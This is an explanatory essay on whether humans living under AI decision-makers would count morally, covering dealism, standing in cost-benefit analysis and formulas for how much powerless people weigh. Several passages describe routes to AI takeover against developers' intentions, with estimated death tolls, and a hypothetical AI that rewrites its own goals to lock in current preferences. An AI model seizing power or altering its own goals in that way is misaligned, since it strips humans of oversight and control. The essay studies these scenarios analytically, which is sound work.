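# Whether people who care about distant strangers would care about humans living under AI decision-makers

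## What the question asks

Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) expect AI systems to take over most of the decisions that humans now make in business, government and law. Suppose this has happened, and AI systems set prices and wages at nearly every large firm, draw up government budgets and decide court cases. Several billion humans raise children, go to concerts and perhaps even vote, and some of them are rich, but nothing important depends on what any of them chooses. The question is who among the people living today would give something up to make those humans' lives better, and why. They might give up money, a cheaper product or a few years of faster economic growth. Some might do so because their own grandchildren may be among those billions. Others may think that being human is reason enough, or that anyone who can suffer deserves some consideration.

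Many people already make sacrifices for strangers, such as donating to famine relief on other continents or paying taxes for crash barriers that will save somebody they will never hear of. The question is whether they would also care about humans living under AI rule. This is partly a psychological question, which experiments and surveys can inform. It is also a philosophical one, because some definitions of value count those humans only if somebody with power cares about them.

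### Decision-makers, successors and replacement

Parts of the opening case already exist on a small scale. In San Francisco, an AI agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude model, manages a shop that sells candles, snacks and books. The start-up Andon Labs gave it $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees to supervise, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). In April 2026, the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would deliver half of the country's government services within two years. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026) describes the plan as a phased rollout across ministries, and Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* reports that the government had 17 technology partners for it by late November. In Los Angeles County, half a dozen civil judges have a tool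 that summarises legal motions and drafts tentative rulings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026).

These systems decide things in the sense the opening case requires if they are *decision-makers*, meaning beings whose choices, alone or with others, settle how society uses its resources and rules. Most adults alive today are decision-makers in a small way, because shoppers and voters settle little individually but shoppers together settle a lot. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how humans might lose their influence step by step, cites a figure of roughly 70% for consumer spending's share of the US economy. Infants and farm animals are not decision-makers.

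Luna may not count as a decision-maker, despite its job. One of the shop's employees was late for about 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months before but had apparently lost track of it, so the researchers asked it to look up the policy and judge whether the employee still suited the role. Luna recommended dismissal, with a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as the alternative. Andon Labs called this the first known case of an AI boss firing a human, but Business Today's *AI boss fires human employee after repeated lateness* reports that human staff reviewed the recommendation and held the final conversation. By the definition above, the humans at Andon Labs were therefore still the decision-makers.

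A human signature is also weak evidence that a human made the decision. The Los Angeles judges must review and edit each draft before they adopt it, and the court's spokesman likened the tool to the law clerks who have always helped judges. The county's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, was less comfortable with it, and pointed out that a draft greatly influences the position of a judge who has not yet taken one. A judge is still the decision-maker if they read every draft closely and sometimes throw one out, but not if they sign whatever arrives. Many cases fall in between, and there is no obvious place to draw the line. An official title doesn't settle the question either. Albania made an AI system called Diella a minister in September 2025, with the task of rooting out corruption in public contracts, but Diella is a decision-maker only if its choices actually determine who wins those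 contracts.

An *AI successor* is an AI system that holds the decision-making role humans once held. The term doesn't imply that humans have died, just as a former president may live for decades after a successor takes office. *Replacement* is the change by which AI systems become the decision-makers and humans stop being so. It has not happened if AI systems merely join humans in deciding, or if a dictator rules through an army of obedient machines, because in both cases at least one human still decides. Replacement is distinct from *successionism*, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity.

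### Three routes, and who is left alive

Replacement could happen through a gradual loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe firms and states handing more and more work to AI systems because their competitors do, until society no longer needs human labour or consent. This could happen without any AI system plotting to take power.

People could also hand over decision-making to AI deliberately. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), by the pseudonymous philosophy writer Bentham's Bulldog, recommends this, provided people first test the systems thoroughly and find them trustworthy. One way would be to grant AI systems political rights, so that they gained control as their numbers grew.

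AI systems could also seize power. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, defines a takeover as AI systems gaining effectively all power against their developers' intentions. The definition excludes cases where another human group controls the systems, or where the systems gain that power through deals they largely honour.

Humans may survive all three. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two forms of gradual loss of influence. In relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth while their share of economic and political influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich on paper. Kulveit and colleagues think extinction could plausibly follow a gradual loss of influence, but relative disempowerment might not lower anyone's standard of living. In the handover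 that Bentham's Bulldog describes, humans might keep the solar system and a large share of resources while AI systems decide about the rest of the cosmos. "Replacement" is a slightly loose word for that arrangement, since humans would still run the solar system.

An AI takeover might end the human species. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to the death of every human within 300 years. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects around 35% of people to die, which brings the expected toll to roughly half of everyone now living. These are loose numbers from notes that Greenblatt calls low-effort. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, instead expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. On either view, there is a substantial possibility that a great many humans would be alive with no human in charge.

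How AIs came to power could well affect how people feel about the humans living under them. Someone who regards a handover of power as a fair bargain may worry less about those humans than about humans whom AIs have conquered, even if both groups have the same food and housing.

### The trapped miner and the road budget

Nobody today can name the people in the opening case, and most of them may not have been born yet. Economists and philosophers have discussed this category of people since the 1960s, and the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson illustrates it well with an example in *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*.

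A mine has collapsed on one miner, who will certainly die without a rescue. The rescue is expensive, and the same money would pay for safety measures that cut the risk of death for each of 100 other miners by almost one percentage point. On average, those measures would prevent almost one death, so the two options save almost the same number of lives. But everybody knows whom the rescue would save, while nobody could ever find out whom the safety measures saved, because there would be no way to tell which of the hundred would otherwise have died.

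The trapped miner is an *identified person*, a particular individual, already determined, whom a choice would help or harm. The safety measures would benefit a *statistical person*, someone whom the choice will help or harm but whose identity is still undetermined or unknown. Governments regularly make decisions about statistical persons, most visibly in road safety. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one statistical death at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. A programme of crash barriers that lowered the yearly risk of death by one in 500,000 for each of a million drivers would prevent two deaths a year on average. The department would value that benefit at $28.4 million, although nobody would know which two drivers had been saved.

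A person can count as identified without being named. In *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (2012), the philosopher Norman Daniels contrasts someone injured in a wrecked car on a particular street corner with whoever, judging by traffic records, will be in a similar crash tomorrow. The second person may also be identified by tomorrow, so whether someone counts as identified depends partly on when one asks.

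Whether a life is statistical or identified also depends on information. Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, treat the distinction as a continuum and describe it as a two-stage lottery. The first stage assigns each person a level of risk, and the second determines who dies. If nobody knows the result of the first stage, everyone appears to face the same risk and the lives are statistical. If people know the result and the risks are very unequal, the lives are identified. For example, if one of a hundred drivers has failing brakes, each appears to have a one-in-a-hundred chance of being that driver until the cars are inspected. The inspection makes that driver an identified person, although nothing about the cars has changed.

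Humans under AI rule are far towards the statistical end. Stefánsson quotes a definition from Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, in which identified persons are those whom others have picked out as being at high risk of great harm. Knowing someone is not enough to make them identified in this sense. A daughter who is six today could easily be alive when AI systems run the ministries, but her parent has no idea whether she will be one of those who suffer. She seems to fall somewhere between the trapped miner and one of the hundred, and it is not obvious that a parent's concern for her is much evidence of concern for the billions of strangers who would live alongside her.

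### Three questions that are easily confused

"Would anyone care about those humans?" can mean at least three things, and people often mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

*Do people today care about humans who will live under AI rule?* The question is what people alive now would give up for those humans, since a warm feeling without any sacrifice is weak evidence of care. It also matters what they care about. Someone may want future humans to be comfortable and not mind that they decide nothing. Someone else may find the loss of control terrible even if everybody stays comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues lean toward the second view when they describe the mild version of disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential.

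*Could that concern still affect anything after replacement?* Concern changes the world through actions such as voting, buying, striking, donating or passing laws, and after replacement none of these decides anything important. A person in 2026 might therefore care intensely about the humans in the opening case and still make no difference to them. The concern would matter then only if it had produced something that still worked, such as a rule that the AI successors continued to follow, or if the successors took an interest in what humans want.

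*Would the AI successors themselves care?* Surveys of human feeling can't answer this question because it is about the machines, and the machines' own statements are not much help either. When Diella first addressed Albania's parliament, it said that it was there to help human beings, not to replace them, and that it had no ambitions or personal interests. It also said that being called unconstitutional had hurt it. The host of WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025) remarked that people had programmed Diella to talk about feeling hurt. People also programmed it to give those reassurances.

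Any combination of answers is possible. People today might care a great deal, but their concern might have no effect once they lose their influence. Or they might hardly care at all, and the humans in the opening case might still live well because the AI successors turned out to be kind. So somebody who says that people would never let this happen to their grandchildren may be right about what people feel, but that doesn't settle whether they could do anything about it.

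### Whose benefit counts

Whether the opening case is a good future depends on whose benefit counts, so even full answers to all three questions would not settle it.

Kulveit and colleagues measure a society by how far it satisfies what humans want, though they add that this doesn't judge whether the society is ethical or just. By this measure, a future economy could grow enormously and still score close to zero if nearly all of its activity went into vast computing projects of no use to any human. Bentham's Bulldog also counts digital minds, meaning AI systems that have experiences of their own and whose lives can go well or badly. Bentham's Bulldog cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times more digital minds than humans, but warns against taking the number too literally. Even if it is a million times too high, the humans in the opening case are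 a negligible share of the total. Their loss of power then matters very little compared with what the digital minds stand to gain, and a future that Kulveit and colleagues would call a catastrophe can count as close to the best one available.

The two also disagree about facts, particularly how trustworthy AI systems are likely to be. But settling the facts would not end the dispute, since they could agree on every detail of the opening case and still disagree about whether it was good.

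Another way of counting values an outcome by how much it benefits the decision-makers or gives them what they want. This is similar to what the economist Robin Hanson calls dealism, which treats policy questions as a search for deals that give the parties more of what they want. Today most adults count directly on this view, but in the opening case humans count only if a decision-maker cares about them.

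## Value as benefit to those who decide

The *decision-maker view of value* judges outcomes by what they do for the decision-makers. This can mean how much the outcomes benefit them or how well the outcomes satisfy their wants, and the two can differ. A shipowner who wants Arctic terns to survive gets what she wants if they do, even if the birds never did her any good. Economists usually work with wants. On that reading, what happens to people who decide nothing can still count, because a decision-maker may want good things for them.

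The view must also specify whether it means today's decision-makers or future ones. A baby born today makes no decisions but may run a bank in forty years. If we judge a pension reform by its value to today's decision-makers, the baby counts only through its parents and anyone else who cares about it. The baby could count directly if we instead judge the reform by its value to the people in charge when the pensions fall due.

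### Dealism as advice

Hanson presents dealism as a reply to people who call economists' policy recommendations ethically naive. In *Dealism, Futarchy, and Hypocrisy* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson argues that conversations about policy can be about people trying to get what they want with the help of shared advisers, instead of morality. The advisers infer what people want from their actions, then look for the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes where nobody can get more of what they want without somebody else getting less.

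Suppose two neighbours are fighting over a row of dying conifers. One wants light, the other wants privacy, and the trees provide little of either. A slatted fence would give both of them more of what they want, so an adviser can recommend it without judging who is in the right. The adviser can't choose the fence's height in the same way, because every extra foot helps one neighbour at the other's expense. Hanson accepts that advice about the frontier doesn't settle such conflicts.

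People want to be moral and to be seen as moral, but they trade this off against other things they want. Hanson suspects that people like policy debates to sound moral because this makes them seem to care more than they do.

In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares economists to doctors, lawyers and hairstylists, who know little about ethics but are useful because they help clients get what they want. Such advisers can turn clients away, and they make no ethical claims. A divorce lawyer who helps a couple divide their house is not claiming that their children are worthless. If the parents care about the children, the settlement will probably reflect that. If they don't, the lawyer may give advice that serves the parents' wishes but is terrible for the children, and whether the outcome is good is still an open question.

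The decision-maker view answers that question by treating the outcome as good to the extent that it serves the clients. Hanson's posts about advice don't claim this. *Dealism, Futarchy, and Hypocrisy* contrasts dealism with preference utilitarianism, the moral theory that it is right to give everyone more of what they want. Hanson's defence of economic advice therefore supports the conclusion that powerless people don't matter only if one adds a premise about value.

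The economist Bryan Caplan thinks dealism doesn't even work as advice. Writing on Econlib in 2012, he argued that no normal person had ever embraced one of Hanson's proposed deals, and that people often have better ways of getting what they want, such as persuasion, moralizing, trickery and bullying. How well deals work also depends on who offers them and when. The Pope would baffle Catholics by bargaining with them over abortion, but millions listen when he calls it wrong. Offering money to an angry drunk in a bar will probably make him angrier. Caplan suspected that Hanson's real reasons for being a dealist were moral, such as a belief that it is wrong to fight someone who offers a reasonable deal. In *What Is Econ Advice?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson conceded that deals are only one way of getting things and that they work better for some people than for others. But he also thought people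 make many deals without noticing. Someone in a hurry who asks to cut into a queue, for example, is offering deference and a future favour in return.

Caplan's mention of bullying is the part of the criticism most relevant to people without power. A bargain is attractive when the other side can refuse, retaliate or withhold something useful. If the weaker side can do none of these, the stronger side may have no reason to bargain with it, and an adviser who only improves the deals people choose to make will not help the weaker side.

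Caplan (2010) had earlier objected to Hanson's claim that economic efficiency helps to "get us all more of what we want", arguing that it helps those who want the efficient outcome and hurts those who don't. Hanson's standard answer is that gains and losses tend to cancel out over many decisions. Caplan accepted that some of them do, but not that they do so for everyone. In *On Liberty vs. Efficiency*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes a narrow exception. If economists estimate fairly, the only people who should expect to lose from following their advice across many topics are those who are repeatedly hurt more than economists think and can't credibly show it. Hanson calls this possible but extreme, though it seems fairly ordinary for beings who can't speak.

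### Dealism as morality

In *Dealism* (2017), a post on his blog Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey borrowed Hanson's word for the more ambitious view that morality itself consists of rules, agreements and deals, especially ones that everybody could adopt. He uses "deal" very broadly. It covers a cat showing affection in return for being petted, and two strangers who each behave well when nobody is looking because they expect the other to reason the same way.

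McCluskey defends this view by arguing that most moral theories can explain either why morality is good for the world or why an individual should bother with it, but not both. A theory based on deals explains both, because people adopt broad agreements only if they are mostly good, and nearly everyone has some incentive to join them. McCluskey would like distant strangers to follow utilitarianism, but people won't be that altruistic without ideal incentives. Dealism aims for as many of utilitarianism's benefits as people will agree to.

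The drawback is that the moral circle grows only as fast as cooperation does. People have important dealings with members of their own group and few with animals or people born millions of years from now, so, McCluskey writes, "we only have tiny incentives to include them in our moral sphere". This would explain why cruelty to cats upsets many people who don't think much about pigs. McCluskey counts this limit in dealism's favour, because other theories either exclude animals and the far future by ad hoc rules or include them and reach conclusions that hardly anyone will act on.

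Even this version is a theory of which rules people have reason to follow. Someone could accept all of it as an explanation of why pigs get so little protection and still think their suffering is bad, whereas on the decision-maker view it is bad only if some decision-maker minds.

### How much an outsider weighs

A formula makes the difference between insiders and outsiders exact. Write uᵢ for the benefit that person i gets from an outcome, leaving aside any concern for others. Write aᵢⱼ for how much i cares about a unit of benefit to j, compared with a unit of benefit to i. What i wants overall is then

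Uᵢ = uᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼuⱼ

where the sum runs over everyone other than i. The value of the outcome is the total of Uᵢ over the decision-makers and nobody else:

V = Σᵢ Uᵢ

A person's weight is the sum of the coefficients on their benefit across all the decision-makers' Uᵢ. A decision-maker's benefit has a coefficient of 1 in their own Uᵢ and also appears in the Uᵢ of every other decision-maker who cares about them, so their weight is 1 plus the sum of that concern. Somebody outside the group has no Uᵢ in the total and counts only through decision-makers' concern for them, so their weight is the sum of the aᵢⱼ that decision-makers place on them.

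Suppose two parents make every decision for a household with a baby. Each parent cares half as much about the other as about themselves, and 0.8 times as much about the baby, so each parent has a total weight of 1.5 and the baby has 1.6. Outsiders can therefore weigh more than insiders, but their position is less secure. If the parents cared only about themselves, each would still have a weight of 1, and the baby would have none. Hostility would be worse still, since a negative aᵢⱼ can make an outsider's suffering count as a gain.

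In a large group, the missing 1 may hardly matter. In a town of a million decision-makers who each care about everybody else a thousandth as much as about themselves, an orphan who decides nothing has a weight of 1,000, and each decision-maker has a weight of about 1,001. Even this weak concern makes their weights nearly equal. But if the decision-makers care about the orphan only a millionth as much as about themselves, and still care about each other as before, the orphan's weight falls to 1 and theirs stays at about 1,001. Concern for an outsider can therefore be weak, as long as it is comparable to the concern insiders have for each other.

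### Counting the same benefit twice

Many economists would object to the formula because it counts the benefits of popular people several times. Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, illustrates the problem with an example of two housemates, Alice and Bob, who can rent a larger flat for an extra $250 a month. Alice would pay $100 for a study and Bob would pay $100 for a lounge. Each would also pay $50 for the other to get the room they want. It seems that the benefits add up to $300 and that they should take the flat.

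But if they split the rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 to them. Each is $25 worse off and sorry about the other's $25 loss. The calculation went wrong because it included Alice's pleasure at Bob's lounge but not her regret at Bob's rent. If the calculation includes both, the flat is worth taking only if the rent is below $200, which is also the answer if Alice and Bob ignore each other's feelings. Bergstrom concludes that analysts should add up what people would pay for their own benefit, as long as people's concern for others respects what those others want for themselves. Conventional practice does the same, according to *Citizen Preferences and BCA*.

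Bergstrom sets out the rule's limits. A project that passes the test could be paid for in a way that leaves everybody better off, but so could some projects that fail it, because people may willingly accept a loss for someone they care about. If people care only about others' safety, and not the rest of their welfare, the correct sum lies somewhere between the private values and the full altruistic ones. Michael Hanemann did not accept the rule, arguing that a payment made out of altruism is as legitimate as any other.

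Bergstrom cites a survey by Viscusi, Magat and Forrest in Greensboro, North Carolina, in which people said they would pay, on average, about five times as much to reduce a hazard for the whole state as to reduce it for themselves alone. Extending the benefit to the whole United States raised this only to about six times. The payments were hypothetical, so they may well overstate what people would actually give.

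Caring about other people's overall happiness can create a loop. If a woman enjoys her dinner, her husband is happier, which makes her happier, and so on. The decision analysts Bell and Keeney therefore wanted to include only each person's own enjoyment. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, show that the loop normally settles down. If husband and wife each put 80% of the weight on their own enjoyment and 20% on the other's overall happiness, the final weights are about 83% on their own enjoyment and 17% on the other's. The loop fails to settle only in unusual cases, such as when each cares twice as much about the other's overall happiness as about their own enjoyment. The formula for V avoids the loop because it uses other people's own benefit, uⱼ.

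Ignoring altruism is harmful when it concerns outsiders. Alice can ignore her concern for Bob because the sum already includes Bob's own valuation, but it includes no valuation for the orphan. Suppose the town is considering a programme that would benefit the orphan by one dollar. If an analyst adds up only what the townspeople would pay for their own benefit, the programme is worth nothing. If the analyst asks what each of them would pay if the programme depended on them alone, each offers a tenth of a cent, and a million of them together offer $1,000 for a benefit of one dollar.

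Bergstrom discusses the same difficulty with whooping cranes, which people may want to preserve without ever expecting to see one. It is better to ask how large a tax people would accept for themselves and everyone like them. In the town, people would then weigh the orphan's dollar against their neighbours' taxes as well as their own, and would accept a total of just under one dollar. The formula gives the same answer, because the orphan's weight is just under a taxpayer's. So the remedy for double counting is to include people's concern about the costs to others too. If an analyst instead removes all concern for others, the orphan's benefit is not counted at all.

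### Who has standing

Economists use the term *standing* for the question of whose benefits to count, by analogy with the right to bring a case before a court. Whittington and MacRae drew attention to it in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis* (1986), whose hard cases include foreigners, illegal immigrants, fetuses and criminals. They list several ways to give someone standing. The person may take part in the decision, or the analyst may count their preferences. If the person can't express preferences, the analyst may count their welfare instead, or someone they didn't choose may represent them.

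On the decision-maker view, only people who take part in decisions count directly. A baby's welfare, for example, counts only with the weight its guardian and other decision-makers give it, which may be more than 1 or may be zero. An analyst who gives the baby standing would instead include its welfare in the sum whether or not anyone cares about it.

No way of settling who has standing is neutral. Trumbull (1990), in *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?*, tries to settle particular cases from the value assumptions behind the method. Zerbe (2018), in *The concept of standing in benefit-cost analysis*, adds that analysts must also decide which preferences to count, such as whether to include a criminal's gains, and over what period. An analyst who stops counting after thirty years has, without discussing it, excluded most of the people not yet born.

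Regulators also sometimes count harm to some people through other people's concern about it. Posner and Sunstein (2020) describe rules that exist because people find the way a product is made morally troubling, for instance because it harms children, people in other countries or animals. The concern is usually about a concrete harm, such as lost lives. But if the foreigners who die have no standing, the analyst can count only how much their deaths bother citizens.

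### Four views it resembles

On the decision-maker view, an orphaned baby's pain has no weight if no decision-maker cares about the baby. This case distinguishes the view from several others that sound similar.

Some people think that value is always relative to a valuer, so that an unlocked henhouse is good relative to the fox and bad relative to the farmer. On this view, a valuer doesn't need power. The baby's pain is bad relative to the baby, even if everyone in charge is indifferent to it. The view also gives no reason to add the valuers' verdicts together, whereas the decision-maker view adds up the verdicts of the powerful and treats the total as value.

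Welfarism is the view that only well-being is valuable in itself. *Near-Utilitarian Alternatives*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes utilitarianism as combining welfarism with impartiality, which gives equal weight to everyone's well-being. Utilitarianism therefore counts the baby's pain in full. The decision-maker view can also be welfarist, but it isn't impartial. It would coincide with utilitarianism if everyone were a decision-maker and nobody cared about anyone else, because V would then be the plain sum of everyone's benefit.

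Another thesis is that whatever is good must be good for someone, so a beautiful planet that nobody ever sees would have no value. A person can believe this and still care a great deal about the baby, because things can be good for the baby.

David Gauthier's contractarianism comes closest. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier argued that moral rules are constraints that rational, self-interested people would accept because everyone does better when everyone keeps to them. Animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth fall outside this morality because they can't contribute to the mutual gain. The baby is at best a doubtful case, since it may contribute one day. But Gauthier asked what people owe each other, not which outcomes are good, and included people based on whether they can contribute, not whether they make decisions. A farm labourer with no say in anything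 can contribute, so Gauthier's morality includes them. When a reader of *Dealism, Futarchy, and Hypocrisy* asked how dealism differed from contractarianism, a reply in the comments on Overcoming Bias drew a similar distinction between contractarianism, which is about morality, and dealism, which is about wants.

### Animals, infants, slaves and the unborn

In the discussion under *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* (Dai, 2010), Hanson called dealism "my version of utilitarianism". He warned that people who start by ignoring possible creatures might go on to ignore future ones, then animals, then perhaps people with low IQ, until only their own friends counted. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory, asked him why a morality of deals would give any weight to animals or people with low IQ, since they have little to offer in return.

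Hanson replied that "deals can be lopsided" and that those with little to offer may get little. Another commenter said that this was why he ignored the preferences of chickens, and that it sounded more like might-is-right than utilitarianism. When Dai pressed the point that animals can't reciprocate, Hanson added that creatures also get weight because others who have things to offer care about them. The formula represents this second source of weight as aᵢⱼ. It leaves out the first, which is what a creature itself can offer. A real deal gives more to those who have more to offer, but the formula gives every decision-maker the same starting weight of 1.

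Hanson's answer is an accurate description of bargaining, but I don't think it stops the slide down the slope.

While it is alive, a pig has little to offer those who decide, and few of them care about it, so it gets almost no weight from either source.

Infants usually do well, because most have parents who love them. Orphans are a harder test, and Caplan used them in a 2009 debate with Hanson. His example, described in *The Caplan-Hanson Debate*, is a world whose only people are a slave trader, 10,000 penniless orphan slaves and Hannibal, a millionaire cannibal. Caplan argued that Hanson's standard of efficiency recommends selling Hannibal the orphans to eat, since they can't outbid him. According to Caplan, the most Hanson would say in reply was that he was merely an adviser helping people get what they want.

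Hanson could have given a better reply. *On Liberty vs. Efficiency*, written for the same debate, measures a person's loss from a deal by the compensation that would make them indifferent to it. No payment would make an orphan indifferent to being eaten, so the deal fails if the orphans' losses count. It passes if the analyst counts only what the orphans could pay to prevent it, or if the orphans have no standing. They have no standing on the decision-maker view, because Hannibal and the trader make all the decisions. Neither cares about the orphans, so the meal counts as a pure gain. The example is therefore a stronger objection to the decision-maker view than to the standard Caplan was attacking.

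On Bayesian Investor, McCluskey asks whether dealism endorses slavery under some conditions and answers "sort of." If slaves in 1800 had too little influence to bargain their way out, dealism offered no workable way to abolish slavery then. But neither did any other moral system without a convincing argument for being moral, and McCluskey challenges critics to name one that people didn't know in 1800 but would have used to end slavery if they had. McCluskey adds that people with no direct stake in slavery helped undermine the laws on runaways, and that the costs of runaways helped erode support for slavery.

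This is a reasonable answer to what could have freed slaves in 1800, but it doesn't address whether slavery was bad. Someone can call slavery evil without proposing a way to end it. On the decision-maker view, a slave's suffering was bad only to the extent that free people minded it. So each time the abolitionists persuaded someone, the same whipping would have become slightly worse. Most people would say that it had always been just as bad and that the converts had finally recognized this.

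The unborn can't bargain, and often nobody can say who they will be. In *The Fatal Flaw of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Crespi (2008) argues that any social policy eventually changes the genetic identity of everyone in later generations, and that cost-benefit analysis ignores this. Decision-makers can still care about whoever comes to exist, as people do when they plan for grandchildren they don't yet have. But that concern depends on the people who have it and may not outlast them.

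In the original post, Dai imagined a highly intelligent AI whose goal was to satisfy the preferences of whoever was alive each time it made a decision. The AI would foresee that its goal would change as people died and others were born, so the best way to serve its current goal would be to rewrite itself to satisfy the people alive at that moment forever. Later generations would count only if those people happened to care about them. One commenter was content with this, since many people alive now do have preferences about future people.

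Another commenter, denisbider, raised a difficulty for Hanson's answer about lopsided deals. Once an AI decides everything, no other creature has anything to offer it or threaten it with. Denisbider concluded that every creature's interests should then count equally. Dai instead expected that the AI's values would reflect those of its programmers, and that under Hanson's approach, people who hadn't helped build it would count only as much as the helpers cared about them.

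## The argument that humans drop out when AI systems decide

On the decision-maker view, an orphan who decides nothing counts only if somebody with power cares about the orphan. Humans living under AI rule could end up in the same position. No single author seems to have set out the whole argument for this, so the version below is a reconstruction:

1. An outcome is valuable to the extent that it benefits the decision-makers or gives them what they want.
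2. AI successors will become the decision-makers.
3. Humans will stop being decision-makers.
4. A human's benefit will then count only if some decision-maker cares about that human.
5. Nothing guarantees that any decision-maker will.
6. So nothing guarantees that what happens to humans will count at all.

The conclusion is weaker than the claim that humans *will* drop out of value. The AI successors might care about humans a great deal, so the stronger claim needs the further premise that they won't. The argument also needs two separate changes, since AI systems could gain power without humans losing all of theirs. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales asks what would have to be true for AI systems gaining power to lead to humans losing theirs.

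McCluskey has come closest to stating the argument. In *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* (2025), he replied to the economist Scott Sumner, who thinks agents become more ethical as they become more intelligent. McCluskey divides this hope into two claims. He is over 90% confident that cooperative beings, with ethics at least as advanced as ours, will dominate the world. He is much less sure that they will cooperate with humans, which he thinks depends on factors such as how burdensome humans are to deal with and whether AIs have altruistic goals. These claims cover steps 4 and 5, but McCluskey doesn't define value there, and his older post on dealism doesn't discuss AI. Hanson has written about humans who have no useful work left to offer, but mainly as a problem of law and investment.

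### A thousand AI decision-makers

Suppose 1,000 AI systems make every important decision and humans make none. Each AI gives a weight of 1 to its own benefit, *a* to each human's benefit and *b* to the benefit of each other AI. Adding up across the decision-makers gives these total weights:

H: 1000*a*

AI: 1 + 999*b*

If *a* = 0.001 and *b* = 0, each AI cares about a human a thousandth as much as about itself, and doesn't care about other AIs at all. A human and an AI then both have a weight of 1, so humans count as much as the AIs that rule them, despite having no power. If *b* rises to 0.01, the AIs care more about each other and just as much about humans as before. A human still has a weight of 1, but an AI now has a weight of 10.99, about eleven times as much. If *a* = 0, humans have no weight, whatever *b* is.

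As in the town of a million, the weight of 1 that each AI gives its own benefit matters less as the population grows. If *b* is above zero, the ratio of a human's weight to an AI's approaches *a*/*b*. With a million AIs, *a* = 0.001 and *b* = 0.01, the ratio is almost exactly a tenth. Humans could do badly if the AIs are copies of one system and care about each other nearly as much as about themselves. With 1,000 AIs, *a* = 0.001 and *b* = 0.9, a human has about one nine-hundredth of an AI's weight.

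A decent weight doesn't guarantee that humans will be treated decently. Suppose humans and AIs both have a weight of 1, and a hospital would take 100 units of benefit from the AIs and give humans 500. The hospital is clearly worth building. But an AI that funded it alone would give up 100 units for something it values at only half a unit (500 × 0.001), so it would refuse. If all 1,000 AIs contributed equally, each would give up a tenth of a unit for something it values at half a unit, and all of them would gain. Humans would therefore depend on the AIs having something like a tax system, as well as on their goodwill.

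### Whoever decides then, or whoever decides now

The argument looks stronger than it is if one switches between meaning today's decision-makers and meaning whoever decides at the time.

Suppose that in 2090 an AI-run energy ministry cuts off the heating to a human city because the electricity is slightly more useful in a data centre. If "decision-makers" means whoever is deciding at the time, this can be bad only if the AI successors care about the people affected. If they are indifferent, the extra computing counts in favour of the outcome and the freezing city doesn't count against it, however horrified people in 2026 would have been.

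If the decision-makers are the people who decide today, the freezing city is bad to the extent that those people care about whoever will live there, even if the AI successors are indifferent. Some residents may also count directly, because a twenty-year-old shopper in 2026 is a decision-maker now and could still be alive in 2090.

On this present-day reading, replacing human decision-makers with AIs doesn't change who counts. A prime minister born in 2050 would count only through the concern of people alive today, even if humans kept all their power, and so would an AI successor built in 2050, because neither decides anything now. Someone changes the meaning of "decision-makers" partway through the argument if they accept the first premise because it sounds like a description of what people today want, and then conclude that humans lose their value when AIs take office.

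The concern required could be small. As with the orphan in the town, what matters is how it compares with the concern today's adults have for each other.

An adviser whose clients are alive in 2026 would naturally use the present-day reading. The other reading seems fairer to later generations, since it doesn't let the people of one year judge every year after it. But it has the strange consequence that people could make the future better by handing power to beings who are very easy to please.

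### How much say is still a say

The premise that humans stop being decision-makers is easy to overstate. *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (Hanson, 2016) describes a world where robots do most of the work and make most of the concrete decisions that require detailed understanding of context. Humans might still choose the most abstract and symbolic policies. People who chose the tax rate and left everything else to machines would still be decision-makers.

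Losing influence for a while is also different from losing it for good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could end or permanently damage civilization, represents human influence as a number between 0 and 1 and counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. People often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules or dismiss whoever is in charge.

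The decision-maker view handles partial influence badly because it gives every decision-maker a starting weight of 1, however little they decide. A human who owns and votes one share in a company would therefore count directly, on the same terms as an AI that runs a continent. If the human sold the share and had no other say in anything, they would lose that starting weight.

A defender of the view could avoid this by making the starting weight proportional to power. Humans' weight would then shrink gradually with their share of power, instead of disappearing on a particular day. This version seems more sensible, but it means humans can lose almost all their direct weight while still owning houses, shares and voting cards.

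### Law in place of shared values

Hanson is the best-known defender of the idea that humans can do well among AIs that don't share their values. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he asks readers to imagine that they must leave their country and choose another. Most would look for a place where they could prosper and where the law protected them from theft and violence, rather than check how its people answered a survey about values. Hanson thinks that once robots are vastly more capable than people, the choice is like picking a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property. If robots keep the peace with humans by the same law they use among themselves, humans' "retirement income" should buy them a comfortable, though not central, place.

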